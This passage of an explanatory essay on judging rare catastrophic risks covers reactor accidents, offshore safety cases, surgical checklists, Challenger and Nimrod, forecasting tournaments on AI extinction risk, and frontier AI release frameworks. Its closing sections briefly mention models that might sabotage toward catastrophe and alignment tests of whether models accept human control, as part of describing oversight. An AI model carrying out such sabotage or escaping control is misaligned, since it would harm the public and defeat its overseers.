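Severe reactor accidents have been more frequent than most risk estimates would suggest. The world's power reactors have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years, with three severe accidents, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. That is about one per 7,000 reactor-years, while estimates for Western plants are commonly below one per 10,000 and often far below. The comparison is rough, because Chernobyl's design was unlike any Western reactor's and many plants had no comparable estimate. But Fukushima showed that such estimates can be far too low if they treat failures with a common cause as independent. In 2011 an earthquake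 cut off the plant's grid power, and the tsunami it caused flooded the generators. Multiplying the probabilities of those two failures would have made the combination seem almost impossible.

Risk assessment has therefore been more useful for showing owners what to fix than for estimating how safe a plant is. The precursor record is consistent with fewer dangerous events, but it doesn't show how much of that is due to risk assessment rather than everything else that changed after 1979.

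### Offshore oil

On 6 July 1988, workers on the Piper Alpha platform in the North Sea restarted a pump that had been out of service for maintenance. Gas condensate leaked and exploded, and the fires killed 167 people. British rules at the time specified in detail what equipment and procedures companies had to have, which gave companies little reason to look for dangers specific to their own platforms.

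Lord Cullen's inquiry made 106 recommendations. The first, quoted in *Are Safety Cases past their sell by date* (Thompson and Taylor, 2018), was that every operator should have to submit a safety case for each installation. A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Offshore, the operator has to identify what could cause a major accident and show that it has reduced the risk as far as is reasonably practicable. From the end of November 1995, nobody could legally run an installation unless the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the British regulator, had accepted its safety case.

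The regulator's own early assessment was favourable. HSE's *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995) used operators' estimates, from 13 safety cases, of the risk of death before and after their planned improvements. By these estimates, expected deaths across the installations fell from 4 a year to 1.19, a reduction of 70 percent.

The companies predicted this reduction rather than measuring it, and they needed HSE's approval. Three old platforms accounted for 82 percent of the reduction. The starting figure also looks too high. The 13 installations employed about 8 percent of the offshore workforce, so if they were typical, about 50 offshore workers would have died each year, well above the industry's actual losses even with Piper Alpha included. HSE acknowledged that the numbers were uncertain and that companies were also modifying old platforms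 for commercial reasons.

Of 21 companies surveyed for the same evaluation, nine said the regulations had directly influenced how they managed safety. Most of the others credited Cullen's report. Managers generally thought that changes in attitudes and procedures had mattered more than new equipment. But about 80 percent of the spending to carry out Cullen's recommendations went on hardware, according to the Oil & Gas Journal's *U.K. Offshore Safety Regime Raises New Challenges*. Some of that hardware probably resulted from writing safety cases, so its effect isn't entirely separate from that of the procedures.

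Oil and gas leaks (hydrocarbon releases) provide a better test because they are the usual first step towards a fire or explosion. In *What Difference has the Cullen Report made*, Acheampong, Phimister and Kemp analysed leaks from 1995 to 2011, allowing for the number of installations and their age, type, location and water depth. Leaks fell by 3.2 percent a year, which the researchers took as support for the safety case regime.

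Their more detailed results are less supportive. When they accounted for the oil price, the downward trend was no longer statistically significant. Their year-by-year estimates show almost no change for a decade. The rate was about 3 percent above its 1995 level in 2004 and 42 percent below it by 2008. If safety cases caused the fall, they took more than ten years to have that effect. The regulator's campaign of maintenance inspections, which began in 2004, fits the timing better. The data also begin after the regulations did, so nobody can compare releases under the old and new rules.

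The improvement since then is too large to dismiss. The table compares the yearly average from the researchers' data with recent figures from the industry's trade body, OEUK, in its *Quarterly HCR Stats 2024 Q4* (2025) and *Quarterly Offshore Hydrocarbon Release Report 2025* (2026).

| | Minor | Significant | Major |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly average, 1992–2012 | 105 | 100 | 10 |
| 2023 | 64 | 21 | 0 |
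| 2024 | 65 | 27 | 0 |
| 2025 | 48 | 19 | 0 |

The North Sea now produces far less oil and gas from fewer platforms, which accounts for some of the fall. Classification also affects the count. According to minutes published by HSE (2025), officials had downgraded some large gas releases because of where they happened or because they were unlikely to escalate. That may be sensible, but it makes "no major releases" a slightly weaker claim than it sounds. In 2017 a Shell platform leaked more than 1,750 kilograms of hydrocarbons. An inspector quoted in HSE's *Shell UK fined £560,000 following major hydrocarbon release* said that in most years there were still several leaks that could be catastrophic if they ignited.

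Even the specific mistake behind Piper Alpha persists. Before maintenance, workers are supposed to isolate equipment by closing it off so that nothing can flow into it. HSE's *Offshore process isolation failures present major accident hazard risk* (December 2025) named isolation failures as one of the main causes of releases and reported that inspectors were still finding serious failings on offshore installations, all of which need an accepted safety case.

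### Surgery

Surgical operations are so common that researchers can count deaths instead of relying on near misses. Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009), in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, introduced a 19-item checklist at eight hospitals in eight countries. The surgical team reads it aloud before anaesthesia, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the room. Team members introduce themselves, confirm the patient's identity and the planned operation, and say what might go wrong.

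Researchers recorded 3,733 operations before hospitals introduced a surgical safety checklist and 3,955 afterward. Deaths fell from 1.5 to 0.8 percent, and serious complications from 11 to 7 percent. Hospitals around the world soon adopted the checklist.

A much larger test followed in Ontario, where from July 2010 the government required hospitals to report publicly on their use of checklists. In *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014) compared the three months before the change with the three months after it at 101 hospitals.

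| | Eight hospitals, 2009 | Ontario, 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Operations before and after | 3,733 and 3,955 | 109,341 and 106,370 |
| Deaths | 1.5 to 0.8 percent | 0.71 to 0.65 percent |
| Complications | 11.0 to 7.0 percent | 3.86 to 3.82 percent |

The small fall in deaths in Ontario was not statistically significant. The data are compatible with anything from a 20 percent reduction in the odds of death to a 3 percent increase. Checklists may still have helped, and if the fall was real, it meant about 60 fewer deaths in three months. But the data rule out anything close to the halving of deaths in the earlier study.

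Part of the difference comes from where the hospitals were. In the four hospitals in richer countries, the death rate fell only from 0.9 to 0.6 percent, which could have been chance. The clearest gains were in poorer countries, where the death rate fell from 2.1 to 1.0 percent. Several hospitals there had lacked basic precautions, so they had more room to improve than Ontario's.

The 2009 result also probably overstates the checklist's effect. The researchers tracked six safety measures, such as giving antibiotics on time, and the share of patients who received all six rose from 34 to 57 percent. Even if every death had been among patients who missed at least one measure, that rise would have cut deaths by only about a third, but they fell by nearly half. Better teamwork might explain the rest of the drop, and so might chance, since only about 90 patients in the study died. The study had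 no comparison group of hospitals without the checklist, so other improvements over the same months could have helped too.

It is harder to measure how hospitals used the checklist. In the 2009 study, each hospital had a local leader, support from management and feedback on its weak points. Ontario's hospitals were under a government mandate, and nearly all the large community hospitals reported using the checklist in 99 or 100 percent of operations. Lucian Leape, a Harvard specialist in patient safety, doubted these figures in an editorial covered in The Hospitalist's *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely*. A completed checklist doesn't show that the whole team took part, because a nurse can tick every box while the surgeon is talking about something else.

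This is plausible, but some evidence counts against it. Ninety-seven of the 101 hospitals had run a training or education programme, and those that adopted the checklist early, presumably with more enthusiasm, did no better than the others. Three months may also have been too short for teams to change their habits.

The best comparison comes from Scotland. *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes*, a review of the research, describes a 2019 study by Ramsay and colleagues of hospital admissions there between 2000 and 2014. Deaths among surgical patients fell by 36.6 percent after hospitals adopted the checklist. Non-surgical patients saw no similar improvement, so better hospital care in general is unlikely to explain the fall. But the checklist was part of a national safety programme, and other parts of that programme may have contributed.

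Other results are mixed. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved* reviews 25 studies. In a British one, the death rate fell from 1.9 to 1.6 percent, and in an American one it rose from 0.9 to 1.0 percent. Neither change was significant. A checklist probably saves lives where teams actually use it and where basic precautions were missing, but a government that merely requires one should expect much less.

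### Challenger and Nimrod

The space shuttle Challenger had a more elaborate safety procedure than any operating theatre. Contractors certified in writing that their parts were ready, several levels of managers reviewed each flight, and engineers kept a record of known faults. One was in the rubber O-rings that sealed the joints of the booster rockets. Hot gas had damaged the rings on earlier flights. In 1985 NASA placed a formal constraint on launching until somebody fixed the problem, then waived it for one flight after another.

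On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's boosters, advised against launching Challenger the next morning because cold would stiffen the rubber rings that sealed the booster joints. They wanted to wait until it was at least 53 degrees Fahrenheit (12 Celsius), the lowest temperature at which the seals had flown. NASA managers objected strongly. Thiokol's managers then conferred in private, overruled their engineers and recommended launching. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds into its flight, killing all seven crew members. The presidential commission that investigated found that the NASA officials who made the final decision had not known about the engineers' advice.

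The engineers were right, but they hadn't made the best case. The discussion that evening concentrated on flights with damaged seals, and one of those flights was on a warm day, so temperature seemed to matter little. The commission later included flights with undamaged seals in its analysis.

| Temperature of the seals | Flights | Flights with damage |
|---|---|---|
| 63°F or below | 4 | 4 |
| 66°F or above | 20 | 3 |

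Comparing these two base rates would have taken minutes and might have persuaded someone. But the managers had also reversed the usual burden of proof that night by requiring engineers to show that a part would fail, rather than that it was ready to fly. American analysts later made a similar mistake over Iraq's weapons.

The safety case for the Nimrod, a British military patrol aircraft, was itself flawed. In September 2006 a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had probably escaped and touched a very hot pipe that the designers had placed dangerously close to the fuel system decades earlier. A similar pipe had burst on another Nimrod in 2004.

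The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had finished a safety case for the Nimrod the year before the fire. The safety case was meant to find this kind of hazard. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, reported in 2009 that the people involved had assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years, and had treated the safety case as paperwork. BAE Systems left about 40 percent of the hazards open without making this clear to the Ministry of Defence, and the ministry's independent adviser did not properly check the work.

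An analyst who fills in a matrix after choosing an answer does the same thing on a smaller scale, but a safety case can do more damage. Before the safety case was written, an engineer worried about the pipe could have pointed out that nobody had studied the risk, but afterwards the ministry had an official document implying that the risk had been studied.

### What the successes have in common

The industries with better records get frequent feedback. Surgeons operate every day, and British regulators still learn of more than 60 offshore oil and gas releases a year. By contrast, the shuttle had flown only 24 times before Challenger's last launch, and a long run without disaster had made people more confident in the Nimrod than its design justified. But small failures are useful only if people treat them as warnings. NASA inspected the shuttle's booster seals after nearly every flight, but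 managers came to see the damage as normal because the shuttle kept returning safely.

Shared reporting lets organisations learn from each other's experience. An airline with 50 aircraft may never see a rare fault that turns up several times a year across the whole industry. Airlines have good reason to cooperate, because a crash at one airline also frightens passengers of the others. Reporting also depends on employees believing that they won't be punished for honest mistakes.

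Decision procedures also need someone with the authority to stop work. The surgical checklist creates a pause in which a nurse can speak up before the first cut, and Britain's Health and Safety Executive can refuse to accept a safety case. Thiokol's engineers, however, could only advise against launching Challenger. On the night of the Piper Alpha fire, two neighbouring platforms kept pumping oil into the shared pipeline because their managers were reluctant to halt production without permission from shore.

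Nobody has tested these features separately, and it is easy to find patterns in a few cases whose outcomes are already known. Authority to stop work perhaps has the strongest case, since in both Challenger and Piper Alpha people had the information they needed and carried on. But that authority can exist on paper and still be useless. At an HSE meeting in May 2025, a trade union representative reported maintenance backlogs, a fear of raising concerns, and workers who worried more about their jobs than about safety. An auditor should therefore ask how often workers stopped work in the past year and what happened to them afterwards.

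## Judging risks too rare to count

Many of the worst catastrophes have happened rarely or never, so they are harder to count than surgical deaths or leaks from offshore rigs. Suppose a government wants to know whether a new decision procedure prevents catastrophes at the institutions it regulates. Each institution has a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe in any year without the procedure and a 0.5 percent chance with it. The government runs an ideal trial, in which it gives the procedure to a randomly chosen half of the institutions and waits.

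### How long a direct test would take

If the procedure does nothing, each catastrophe is equally likely to happen in either group. If it halves the risk, the institutions using it will have one catastrophe for every two in the other group, or a third of the total. The government therefore has to determine whether their share is a third or a half.

Researchers usually accept a 5 percent chance of seeing an effect that isn't there, and want an 80 percent chance of detecting a real one, which they call 80 percent power. The number of catastrophes they need is then

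D = ((1.96 × √(1/2 × 1/2) + 0.84 × √(1/3 × 2/3)) / (1/2 − 1/3))² ≈ 68

The 1.96 comes from the 5 percent limit and the 0.84 from the 80 percent power. Each square root measures how much a single toss varies by chance, and the denominator is the difference between the two shares.

A pair of institutions, one from each group, would average 0.01 + 0.005 = 0.015 catastrophes a year. Observing 68 catastrophes would therefore take 68 / 0.015, or about 4,500 years of operation in each group. With 50 institutions in each group, the trial would last about 90 years and end only after 68 catastrophes had happened.

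A larger effect would be easier to detect. If a procedure prevented nine catastrophes in ten, about 9 events and 800 institution-years per group would be enough. But if the initial risk were 1 in 1,000, detecting a halving would take 45,000 institution-years per group. The calculation also assumes that nothing else changes, but the first catastrophe would probably make every institution rethink its procedures.

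A clean record is weaker evidence of safety than people tend to think. If the yearly risk is p, the chance of n years without a catastrophe is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5 percent when p is about 3/n, a result statisticians call the rule of three. After 300 institution-years with no catastrophe, the risk could still be as high as about 1 percent a year. The space shuttle had flown 24 times without a loss before Challenger's last launch, and by the same rule the risk could still have been as high as about one in eight per flight.

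### What to count instead

Precursor events are the most common substitute. If near misses happen 100 times as often as catastrophes, a trial could detect a halving in near misses with only about 45 institution-years in each group. To say anything about catastrophes, though, an analyst also has to know how likely each kind of near miss is to become one. The expected number of catastrophes is

n₁c₁ + n₂c₂ + …

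where n is the number of near misses of one kind and c is the chance that each becomes a catastrophe. Here is an invented example for a group of chemical plants.

| | Before the reform | After the reform | Chance that each becomes a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor near misses a year | 100 | 40 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Serious near misses a year | 4 | 5 | 1 in 1,000 |
| All near misses | 104 | 45 | |
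| Expected catastrophes a year | 0.0050 | 0.0054 | |

Near misses fell by 57 percent, but the risk of catastrophe rose by 8 percent, so it would have been a mistake to treat the fall as a sign of safety. BP made a similar mistake before an explosion at its Texas City refinery killed 15 workers in 2005. A panel led by the former US secretary of state James Baker found that the company had taken improving injury rates as a sign that its refineries were safe from major accidents. American nuclear regulators weight each precursor by its danger, which avoids the simplest version of the mistake, but the weights are estimates.

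The number of recorded near misses also depends on how willing people are to report them, so a manager who encourages honesty may receive more reports even if the plant is getting safer.

Intermediate outcomes are the changes a procedure is supposed to make on the way to preventing harm, such as finishing repairs on time or delaying a launch after a warning. They appear quickly and can show where a procedure is failing. They are misleading when they have little effect on harm, or when people learn to score well on the measure without doing what it is meant to track, as may have happened with surgical checklists in Ontario.

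Institutions can test the people who estimate a risk by scoring their short-range forecasts. Reviewers who are accurate about events in the next year or two may deserve more trust when they estimate risks over the next 50. But the scores are misleading if skill at short-range questions doesn't carry over to long-range ones. A large tournament has produced some evidence on whether it does.

### The tournament on human extinction

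In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 people forecast threats to humanity from AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other sources. About half were superforecasters, and the rest were experts in related subjects. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the organisers rewarded both accurate forecasts and arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

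Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in groups made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. The organisers then merged the groups so that superforecasters and experts could argue with each other. Finally, each team considered another team's reasoning. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) treats the resulting forecasts as the gold standard for estimating future biological catastrophes, but cautions that they are not necessarily correct.

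The median forecasts about AI at the end of the tournament were far apart.

| By 2100 | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes human extinction | 0.38 percent | 3 percent |
| AI kills at least a tenth of humanity within five years | 2.1 percent | 12 percent |

The experts thought extinction was about eight times as likely as the superforecasters did, and months of discussion did little to narrow the gap. This is surprising, since each group had heard the other's arguments and had an incentive to make good ones.

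Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues (2024), in *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, tried again with 22 people chosen because they disagreed. The worried group, all experts, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20 percent. The sceptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12 percent. Together they looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. Neither side moved much towards the other. The participants expected the answer to one of the best questions to close only about 5 percent of the gap, or one percentage point out of twenty.

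The two groups were much closer about the distant future. The sceptics gave a 30 percent chance that AI would do humanity severe harm within the next thousand years, such as extinction or a great loss of population or well-being, and the worried group gave 40 percent. So they disagree partly about how soon the danger will come.

An organisation can't settle such a disagreement by averaging. The plain average of 20 percent and 0.12 percent is about 10 percent, but averaging the log-odds, as the best tournament formulas do, gives 1.7 percent. The two results differ sixfold, and there is no record of past extinctions to test the formulas against.

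Waiting until 2100 won't do much to show whose forecasts were better, either. Nobody could score them if AI had caused extinction. If it hadn't, the result would favour the superforecasters by only 1.03 to 1, since they gave that outcome a 99.62 percent chance and the experts gave it 97 percent.

### How the first forecasts turned out

The tournament also included questions about the near future. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (2025) scored the 38 of 172 that had been settled. Both groups had badly underestimated AI progress on four measures. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to the result that occurred.

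| AI result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems | 9.3 percent | 21.4 percent |
| MMLU, multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects | 7.2 percent | 25 percent |
| QuALITY, reading questions about long texts | 20.1 percent | 43.5 percent |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3 percent | 8.6 percent |
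| Average | 9.7 percent | 24.6 percent |

If the four questions were independent, these results would favour the experts by about 65 to 1, which is the ratio of the two groups' probabilities after multiplying each group's four together. But all four questions depended on how quickly AI models improved, so the results are closer to one piece of evidence than to four. A typical question from the table favours the experts by only about 3 to 1 on its own.

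The experts did worse than the superforecasters on climate technology, though both groups were too optimistic. The experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters expected $4.50 and the actual price was $7.50. Perhaps people who work on a technology tend to expect fast progress in it, which happened to be right for AI and wrong for hydrogen.

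Across all the settled questions, superforecasters and experts answering within their own fields were almost equally accurate, and both did much better than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a lot, though there was no evidence that it beat the trend rule. Many of the questions concerned unlikely events or slow-moving quantities, which suit such rules.

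The Forecasting Research Institute also found that the more accurate participants did not take a particular view of long-range risk. The correlations between short-range accuracy and estimates of the risk of various catastrophes by 2100 were all close to zero.

Nobody can use these scores to argue that the worried participants, or the calm ones, were the better forecasters. Accuracy may still be relevant to long-range judgment, because the scores measure skill too crudely to reveal a modest correlation. There were only 38 questions, and a rule that predicts no change would do well on many of them.

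The AI results don't settle the argument about extinction either, since someone can underestimate how fast a technology will improve and still be right that it isn't dangerous. The results matter more if the superforecasters were calm about AI because they expected it to improve slowly. In that case, faster progress should have made them more worried.

### What experts have predicted since

The institute now surveys a standing group of experts every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes the group's 339 members, who include computer scientists and economists. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions.

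Events seem to have brought experts and superforecasters closer together than argument did. In summer 2025 and again in spring 2026, panellists estimated how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, which halved the gap. However, people who agree about how important AI will be can still disagree about how dangerous it is.

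AI kept progressing faster than the panellists forecast. In the spring survey, they also predicted how long a software task AI could complete with 80 percent success by the end of 2026, measured by the time a human expert would need. The experts' median forecast was 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, the testing organisation METR reported a model that could already handle tasks of 3.1 hours.

Progress in mathematics was a bigger surprise. The Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* reports that the median expert gave a 20 percent chance that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2030. Only one of these seven famous problems had been solved when the panel began. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, describes two solutions within three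 months. OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026, and in November the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis.

Even so, the panel's forecast is unresolved. Under its rules, a problem is solved only when the Clay Mathematics Institute accepts the solution, at least two years after publication. Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who gave 40 percent, thought this requirement might explain why others went lower. A low forecast can therefore mean that people doubt the technology or only that they allowed for the delay. Alexander reports another forecast that is harder to excuse. In the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave AI only a 5 percent chance of solving a Millennium Problem that year.

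Todd (2026) found the same pattern in a wider review, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, which compared forecasts with 18 months of results. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, while the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic.

Some forecasters did overestimate the pace of AI progress. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, described AI automating its own development within a few years. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who co-wrote the scenario, found that measurable progress had run at about 65 percent of the predicted pace, which they later revised to about 75 percent. So an organisation can't assume that every forecast about AI is too low.

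Forecasting what AI can do is also easier than forecasting its effects. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* (2026) examines 421 people's predictions for 2025. Most of them were junior AI professionals who expected fast progress.

| Question | Value when they forecast | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | 2 percent | 40 percent | 41 percent |
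| Score on Cybench, a set of hacking problems | 35 percent | 62 percent | 82 percent |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's biggest problem | 0.4 percent | 2 percent | 0.6 percent |

The forecasters were nearly exact on FrontierMath, but revenue was almost double what they predicted, and public concern was less than a third of what they predicted. They also gave only a 30 percent chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of the chemical, biological and nuclear risk from its models to "high", which it did. One event they thought 30 percent likely is little evidence of poor forecasting, but the questions closest to harm had the least data behind them, as is usual with catastrophic risk.

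### Current estimates of catastrophe

In spring 2026 the panel estimated the chance that AI would cause a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity within five years. Panellists gave separate estimates for a world where AI remains a capable assistant and one where, by 2030, it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical work. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the estimates. Its *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) describes how the institute put a similar question to four leading AI models a few months later.

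| Median forecast | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, slow AI progress | 0.08 percent | 1 percent | 2 percent |
| Experts, rapid AI progress | 1 percent | 5 percent | 10 percent |
| Experts, overall | 0.3 percent | 2 percent | 5 percent |
| Four AI models | 0.47 percent | 6 percent | 12.3 percent |

The experts thought rapid progress would increase the risk fivefold by 2050. If they are right, years of underestimating AI progress would also have made people underestimate the danger. The AI models' estimates also varied. For 2050, the estimate was 1.5 percent from Anthropic's Opus 5 and 7.5 percent from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

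Wording can change the apparent risk far more than this. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports that 272 experts gave at least a 10 percent chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years in 18 of 24 areas of AI risk. The panel's estimate of 0.3 percent by 2030 is less than a thirtieth of that, probably in large part because its definition of a catastrophe, the death of a tenth of humanity, is extreme. Wording also affects forecasts of timing. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of AI researchers in which the median year was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour.

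The panel agreed more about smaller disasters. The median expert gave a 62 percent chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage, and the median superforecaster gave 70 percent. Both gave even odds that such an event, if it happened at all, would happen by 2035. These forecasts are much more useful for checking people's judgment because researchers could score some of them within ten years.

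### Forecasts over decades

Hardly anyone has scored forecasts over longer periods, because the forecasts must have been recorded decades ago. Tetlock had recorded experts' forecasts in 1988 and 1997, and he and his colleagues scored them in *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (2023). The forecasts covered which countries would acquire nuclear weapons and which would see their borders change over the following 5, 10 and 25 years.

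Specialists forecast the spread of nuclear weapons better than generalists did, but they did no better on border changes. As forecasts looked further ahead, accuracy also fell faster on subjects where expertise had not helped with the shorter forecasts. This is the best evidence that accuracy at short range is a guide to accuracy at longer ranges. The benefit of expertise also depended on the subject, so a good record on one kind of question may not transfer to another.

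The researchers chose slow-moving subjects to give forecasters a fair chance. Countries had acquired nuclear weapons and changed borders before, so the experts had base rates to work from. A forecaster estimating the chance of extinction from AI has no earlier cases from which to calculate a base rate.

### Whether short-range skill carries over

People who trust short-range forecasting records can argue that decisions about long-range risk have to rely on somebody's judgment, and that it may as well be the judgment of people who have been right before. Using base rates carefully and being willing to revise an estimate should help with almost any question. The Forecasting Research Institute justifies its AI-made risk estimates partly by citing AI's accuracy on short-range questions.

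Sceptics reply that skill at forecasting one kind of question may not carry over to another. In a discussion of *The case for AGI by 2030*, one commenter notes that superforecasters earned their title by predicting near-term politics, which may not prepare them to forecast a new technology. Their tournament estimates of AI risk also date from 2022, before ChatGPT. Conversely, Nardo (2026) argues in *Forecasting alpha is running out* that some people who predicted AI's technical progress well by taking trends seriously were mostly wrong about politics and culture, and that politics will increasingly determine how AI turns out.

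The sceptics have the stronger case on extinction from AI. Superforecasters have repeatedly done worse than experts on AI progress, and their short-range accuracy did not predict their views on risk. But forecasting records are still useful, since educated members of the public did far worse than either group. A sensible compromise is to use general accuracy to screen out poor forecasters, then give more weight to those with a good record on the subject.

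Better questions would make those records more relevant. In one study, researchers interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters to find near-term events that would change their minds about the risk of extinction. Eight superforecasters then judged how much they would learn from the answer to each question. By their estimates, the resulting questions for 2030 were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions on forecasting websites. This is promising, but eight people's guesses about how they would update their views are weak evidence of what they would actually do.

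Forecasts of how an action would change a risk are hard to score in real life. Alexander describes an attempt to get around this with Freeciv, a strategy game about building civilisations. Researchers can score an AI system's forecasts of cause and effect by reloading a saved game, changing one thing and seeing how the outcome differs. Bad forecasts in the game would be a good reason not to trust the system's advice about real disasters, though good forecasts wouldn't prove much about that advice.

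Sarma and colleagues recommend using forecasts to decide which scenarios to prepare for, instead of planning around one number. Governments already prepare for a war over Taiwan without agreeing on its probability. The advice is good when preparing takes few resources, but a government can't prepare for everything, and it needs at least rough probabilities to choose among scenarios.

Rough estimates are often enough. Suppose the chance of disaster is either 0.38 percent or 3 percent, the two figures from the 2022 tournament. By the rule used for the vaccine stockpile, a precaution that costs 0.1 percent of the harm it would prevent is worth buying at either figure, and one that costs 5 percent is not. The disagreement matters only for precautions that cost between 0.38 and 3 percent of the harm, so better forecasts are worth paying for only in that range.

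## How AI developers decide whether to release a model

Companies that develop frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) have to judge rare dangers every few months. Each time they finish a model, they decide whether to deploy, restrict, delay or withhold it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have published frameworks that explain how they decide. Like the rule for the vaccine stockpile, the frameworks tie precautions to thresholds chosen beforehand, but most of these thresholds are based on what a model can do rather than how likely a disaster is.

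### From testing to release

The three companies use different vocabulary for roughly the same steps:

1. Test the model for dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or break into computer networks. Developers also test its alignment, meaning whether it behaves as intended and accepts human control.
2. Compare the results with the thresholds.
3. Assess the safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous requests and security against anyone stealing the model.
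4. Set out the evidence in a risk report or a safety case.
5. Decide whether to go ahead.
6. Monitor the model in use.

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists commitments that many developers share. One is to test a model thoroughly enough to reveal everything it can do, since a careless tester may wrongly conclude that the model is harmless. Another is to halt development if a dangerous capability appears before the safeguards are ready.

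OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two main thresholds, "High" and "Critical". OpenAI will not deploy a model that reaches "High" until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risks. If a model reaches "Critical", OpenAI also needs safeguards during development. Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels and requires a safety case before the release of any model that reaches one.

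Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has four thresholds.

| What the model could do | What Anthropic plans to do about it |
|---|---|
| Help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons | Keep its filters, access controls and security at least as strong as they are now |
| Replace one of the few world-leading specialists needed to design new weapons of this kind | Extend those protections to more uses, and advise policymakers on early detection |
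| Carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely | Report on the model's abilities and behaviour, and on how the company monitors it |
| Automate or dramatically speed up AI research | Log all critical development work, test alignment systematically and seek outside review |

These thresholds are hard to compare across companies. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) points out that they differ substantially and that nobody has a reliable way to confirm that a model has crossed one.

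Anthropic has also made its commitments less strict. Under the May 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company could deploy a model if its capabilities were far enough below the next threshold, or if the required safeguards were in place. Since February 2026, the policy has separated what Anthropic will do by itself from stricter measures it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic says it can't commit to the stricter measures alone, because if careful developers pause while others continue, the least careful ones will determine the pace of development.

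This is a serious argument, but it means that Anthropic can cross one of its own thresholds without having to stop. According to Anthropic's list of changes, the company issued five versions of the policy between February and July 2026 and revised one of the thresholds in May. Frequent revision makes sense in a new field, but a threshold is a weak commitment if the company can move it before the test results arrive. Anthropic's board has to approve any change, and the company publishes the differences, so weakening the policy quietly would at least be hard.

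### Risk reports and safety cases

Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, not with every release. If it deploys a significantly more capable model in between, it publishes a separate analysis. A risk report describes how the models could cause a catastrophe, what the tests found, how well the safeguards work and how much risk remains, and explains whether the benefits justify that risk. It doesn't have to give the probability of a disaster, so it can meet every requirement without making a prediction that researchers could later score for accuracy.

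In a safety case, the developer has to show that a model is safe enough for a stated use. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, note that the method comes from older safety-critical industries. The use of an oil platform is fairly easy to describe because it has one location and a known purpose, but what a general-purpose model can do depends on what people ask it and which tools they connect to it. A well-argued safety case can still be wrong if it leaves out an important misuse, and Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, found that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems.

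OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that developers should have to document safety before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because each new level of capability brings behaviour that is hard to predict. OpenAI accepts that its own documents fall short of this standard.

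### Who can stop a release

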